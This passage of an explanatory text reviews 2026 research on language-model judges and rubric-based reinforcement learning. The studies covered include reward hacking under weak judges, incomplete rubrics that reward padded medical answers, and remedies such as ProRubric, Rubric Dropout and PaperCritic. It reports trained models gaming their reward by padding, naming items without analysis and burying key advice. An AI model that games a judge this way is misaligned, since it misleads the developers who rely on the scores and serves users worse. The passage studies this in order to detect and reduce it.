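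The evidence that current judges favour longer responses is weaker than the bias's reputation suggests. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did little better than guessing on the response pairs in RubricBench, where the worse response was often longer. But many of the worse responses were also better formatted or more confident, and most of the tasks had nothing to do with criticising an argument. Such results can't show how a current judge would choose between two critiques that differ only in length. A test of that would also need the extra words to be padding, because a longer critique may be better if it gives a reason that the shorter one lacks.

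A confident tone may also be why Qwen 3.6-27B overrated weak critiques by other models, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the critiques' other features. Qwen's ratings barely changed when the researchers paraphrased a critique, which suggests that the exact wording mattered little, but a paraphrase can keep the original's confident tone. A better test would take "The fare may not be what stops drivers" and "The fare is plainly not what stops drivers", add the same evidence to both, and check whether their strength scores are equal, as they should be under LMCA's rubric.

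## What happens when models are trained on quality scores

Developers use quality scores to train models as well as to test them, but the scores are more likely to mislead in training. The texts graded in a test weren't written to suit the judge, whereas training reinforces whatever habits score well across thousands of answers, including any that exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers who trained a judge on LMCA's ratings expected models to exploit its mistakes too.

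### The training loop

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to the same request, a judge scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The process repeats with other requests, often for hundreds of steps. In rubric-based training, the judge is another language model that checks whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and the score is usually a weighted sum of the results. The model being trained normally isn't given the rubric.

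A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares an answer only with other answers to the same request. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four critiques of the free-bus proposal that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the results are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The algorithm then makes the wording of the last critique more probable and the wording of the first less probable, so if the last critique scored well because of its padding, the model learns to pad.

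*Reward hacking* means raising a training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. In rubric-based training it has two main causes. One is judge error, which a better judge would fix. For example, the judge might credit a critique with giving a reason against the councillor's assumption when the critique only mentions the assumption. The other cause, which would remain even with a better judge, is an incomplete rubric. A critique can meet every criterion but bury its one good objection among a dozen weak ones, because no criterion forbids this.

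### When the judge is wrong

To separate these causes, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its scores were not used in training.

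Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

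With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote better medical answers, but under the weak judge their exploitation rates rose by about as much as the smaller model's.

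An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of this. When the researchers compared the judges' verdicts on older models' answers with those of medical and scientific experts, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of about 75% and the strong judge about 80%. The gap probably mattered so much in training because the model kept finding the kinds of answers that the weak judge got wrong. The panel members scored 79% to 81% on the same test, so they may have wrongly rejected some of the credits that count as exploitation.

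The researchers had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. The three kinds were about equally common:

- The criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some (36%). For example, a judge might accept a critique that names the key assumption without giving a reason against it.
- The judge filled in something that the answer had left out (35%).
- The judge accepted a related idea, or an answer on the right general topic, in place of the specific point (29%).

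The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistakes were in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might therefore help with both judges.

A developer could also stop training before the answers get worse, but the weak judge's scores don't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable the model finds those answers without the rubric and with it. The difference, averaged over the words, is normally negative. It approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

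### When the rubric is incomplete

The strong judge did not solve the whole problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same three panel members preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, with these average changes:

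| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether a statement is true or penalise unwanted content. It is easy to list what an answer should mention but hard to list every way it could mislead or ramble. The trained model met more of the inclusion criteria and slightly fewer of the others, and its answers were nearly three times as long.

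The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral, though. Their instructions were to score conciseness among other qualities and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the training had encouraged. No people compared the answers, so the study doesn't show how strongly patients or doctors would share the panel's preference.

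#### Buying back a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up criteria is itself a large part of the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score its answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench criteria written for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on more general criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. The training rubrics did not include these general criteria.

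Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers had found the incentive for this before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore score about six points higher after losing its main recommendation and naming one more relevant item. The tidy essay about free buses similarly beat the better critique by making easy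 points instead of the most important one.

One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two of them a fifth of the time each, independently. Meeting the remaining criterion then earns 4% of the group's weight on average (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 33% if each criterion earned credit separately. An easy criterion therefore earns almost nothing until the model can also meet the harder ones. The researchers' method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

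| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the same checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The shorter limit barely helped, although it left answers more than twice as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric's answers were longer still but more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score after it had read the checklist worked about as well as ProRubric. But every reward in the table recovered less than half of the lost appropriateness. Group scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by completing another.

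Two additions to ProRubric recovered more appropriateness. A criterion rewarding answers that stick to the question and suit the user raised it to 43.1, though this criterion nearly duplicates the doctors' criteria. A penalty for drifting from the untrained model raised appropriateness to as much as 53.6, but coverage then reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

#### Contrary results in dialogue and writing

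The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing, and had two model judges compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. The judges saw no rubric, but their instructions mentioned usefulness, relevance and unnecessary length. The table shows how often they preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and cases where reversing the order of the answers changed a judge's choice.

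| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. They also preferred the trained model in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna only slightly. In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model and GPT-5.6-luna the untrained one, so the conclusion would have depended on which judge was used. The trained model's scientific answers were more complete but also more repetitive, and DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the extra content than to the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did the reverse.

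DeepSeek also scored the answers on four fixed criteria, such as dealing with the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. The trained models' scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Writing therefore improved both in the comparisons and in scores that penalised padding. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that a model may work new material into a story or essay instead of adding it at the end.

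These results are encouraging for essays, which often benefit from more examples and fuller treatment, so a rubric that rewards added content may help a model write better ones. But the judges were models, and like human readers they may favor persuasive or polished writing over well-reasoned writing. The writing tests, which included creative and practical pieces, did not check whether the arguments were sound.

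A critique is also prose, but like medical advice, its value can depend on a single decision. If a critique misses the assumption about the fare, ten true remarks about bus routes don't make up for it. Rubric-based training could therefore make critiques more complete but less useful. A developer could check for this in advance with the same editing test, by deleting the decisive reason from a good critique, separately adding the names of a few standard objections without developing them, and seeing which edit changes the score more.

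### Hiding criteria and repairing rubrics

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides part of a rubric during training to make it harder to exploit. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a request in that step, so the answers' scores stay comparable. If "well organised" counts only half the time, a model gets a less reliable reward for opening every answer with a neat summary. Tests always use the full rubric.

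The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the models' answers to separate test questions. They call Claude's score *gold*, the training judge's score the *proxy*, and the difference between them the *proxy–gold gap*. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and Claude rejects.

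Without dropout, the largest model's gold score on the medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A judge that always scored too high by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because the two scores would rise and fall together. The next table gives the largest model's averages for steps 400 to 600.

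| Test | Criteria hidden | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with dropout hiding half the criteria. Stopping early would have helped more. Even without dropout, the model peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best average in the table. But a developer needs a stronger judge, or a measure like Mahmoud and colleagues', to know when the peak has passed.

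Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than hiding none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still. Another version, called Block Dropout, hides similar criteria together. If two criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden a quarter of the time when they are chosen independently, but half the time when they are treated as a pair. Block Dropout improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

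Dropout hides half the rubric's criteria but can't add new ones, so if no criterion penalises false statements, training with dropout won't penalise them either. The gold judge also graded answers with a rubric, so these results are better evidence about judge error than about faults that rubrics don't cover.

*Rubric Armor*, by a different group, deals with missing criteria before training starts. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues have one model write flawed answers that get full marks and another revise the rubric to catch them. A separate model must confirm that the flaw seriously harms the answer. The answer must then score lower under the new rubric, which must also keep the old one's valid criteria. The revised rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of tests.

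When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers, the rubrics' accuracy at identifying the better of two answers fell from 77.1% to 71.7%, below the 74.0% of the best rival method.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 requests from real users. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. They raised the smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 15.6% to 24.3%. Unrepaired rubrics raised it to 18.2%, and those from the best rival method raised it to 22.8%. For the newest of the three models, the same measure rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%. The repaired rubrics did best on every measure that corrected for length or style, so the gains did not come just from longer answers. But GPT-4.1 did the judging,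 and results on general requests are weak evidence about critiques, because a model that can't tell whether an objection succeeds won't reliably confirm that a critique is flawed.

### PaperCritic

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise research papers. They limited the task to judging whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, leaving out novelty, interest and clarity. To decide what to reward, they had seven AI researchers rate individual criticisms from reviews and explain their ratings. All seven valued criticisms that rested on correct premises and raised a serious concern about a main claim.

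The team collected 23,215 review points on 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the points and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 then scored every point on three scales.

| Score | Soundness | Link to a main claim | Severity, if the point is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An important premise is false | Unrelated | Cosmetic |
| 1 | Some premise remains uncertain | Concerns a side issue | Weakens the evidence, but more support could fix it |
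| 2 | All important premises are true | Targets an important premise or closely related evidence | The central evidence may not hold |
| 3 | (not used) | Directly challenges the claim | The conclusion is unlikely to hold |

A point counts as high-quality if it scores 2 for soundness and at least 2 on both other scales. Only 27% of points met this standard. Among sound points, 95% were linked closely enough to a main claim, but only 49% were severe enough.

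These scales resemble LMCA's but measure strength differently. A reviewer who correctly says that a paper lacks an experiment can get full marks for soundness, because the premise, that the experiment is missing, is true. LMCA's raters would give more credit for a reason to think the paper's claim is false.

#### Can the labels be trusted?

Three doctoral students independently scored 226 points from seven of the papers. The average correlation on whether a point was high-quality was 0.597 between two students and 0.624 between a student and GPT-5.4. The model also matched the students about as well as they matched one another on each separate scale. This supports using GPT-5.4 as a substitute for one such rater, but the sample is small and the students agreed only moderately.

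The labels also strongly favoured model-written points. GPT-5.2 wrote 38% of all the points but 73% of the high-quality ones. By these figures, GPT-5.4 approved about 52% of GPT-5.2's points and only 12% of the human ones. GPT-5.2 may have done better because its prompt asked for substantial concerns, while human reviewers often mention small ones. But GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer and may share GPT-5.2's preferences. The overall correlation with the students' scores can't rule this out. A better check would be to compare the students' scores for human and model points and see whether the gap is as large.

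#### Precision, recall and results

The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the high-quality points. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each whole review with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's points that two other models judge to be high-quality, and recall is the share of the known high-quality points about the paper that the model also raises. A point matches a known one only if it makes essentially the same criticism and is at least as specific.

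The table gives results on 100 papers that were not in the training data, with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| After imitation only | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 44.4 | 25.0 |

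PaperCritic scored higher than much larger models because a larger share of its points were good. Opus 5 found far more of the known problems but also made more points that failed the test. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 12.6. PaperCritic also had the advantage of being trained on GPT-5.4's labels, while the larger models had only written instructions. But it kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading, with an F1 of 44.4 against about 33 for both DeepSeek and Opus 5.

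The evidence from human judges is weak. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the experts had chosen at random, there would have been a 23% chance of at least five preferring PaperCritic's. When the experts chose the five best points from each pair of reviews, 19 of the 35 came from PaperCritic.

The training carried over to other kinds of criticism. On 50 papers from *Nature* and related journals, F1 rose from 22.7 for the untrained model to 58.7. It also rose from 7.2 to 10.5 for code reviews and from 13.8 to 20.1 for legal contracts. In stories with a deliberately introduced flaw, the model identified the main problem 90% of the time, up from 78%. These gains suggest that the model learned more than the stock complaints of machine-learning reviewers.

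Removing the soundness check from the reward lowered precision to 13.1%, while recall stayed at 53.0%, so the model still found known problems but also raised many bad points. Removing recall from the reward instead raised precision to 65.0%, but the model found only 10.3% of the known problems.

The model also repeated certain phrases after reinforcement learning. "Can you", as in a request for more evidence, appeared in 72% of its points, compared with none after imitation alone. "But it is unclear that" appeared in 42%, up from 0.3%. Points with these phrases were more often sound, and more often matched a known problem, than points without them. But a question asserts less than an objection, so it has fewer premises that could be false. The reward may have taught the model to ask for missing evidence when it could have argued that a claim was wrong.

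#### What happens to original criticisms

Like PeerReview Bench, PaperCritic's reward favours criticisms that somebody has already made. Suppose a model writes eight points, of which four are high-quality, and three of those four match three of the six known problems. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model replaces a bad point with a good one that nobody has raised before, precision rises to 0.625, recall doesn't change and F1 rises to 0.56. If the replacement instead matches a fourth known problem, recall rises too and F1 reaches 0.65. The known criticism raises F1 by more than two and a half times as much as the novel one, even if both are equally good.

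Ryu and colleagues also tried rewarding each point separately. This favored known problems much more strongly, since a good point earned 1 if it matched a known problem and 0.1 if it didn't. Once the model had covered all the known problems, it lost 0.25 for each further point, however good the point was. This version had an F1 of 37.1, lower than the main version's.

The researchers accept that an unmatched point may be correct and useful. They also had a practical reason to reward recall, since the model found few of the known problems without that reward. But because GPT-5.2 wrote most of the known high-quality points, the model largely learned to raise the problems GPT-5.2 would raise. If many developers trained critics on the same points, authors who consulted several of those critics might get the same few objections from each.

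An alternative is to give the full reward for any good point the model has not already made in the same review. This would depend much more on the judge, which would have to assess points that no earlier reviewer had raised, and the model might learn to invent unusual objections that merely sound correct. During training, experts could check a sample of the points that match no known problem and add the good ones to the list.

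That would still leave out some of the most useful criticisms. Ryu and colleagues removed review points that cited other work, and they gave their model only the paper. Under the same limits, a critic of the free-bus proposal could question the councillor's reasoning about fares but could not look up the timetable and find that the last bus leaves at five.
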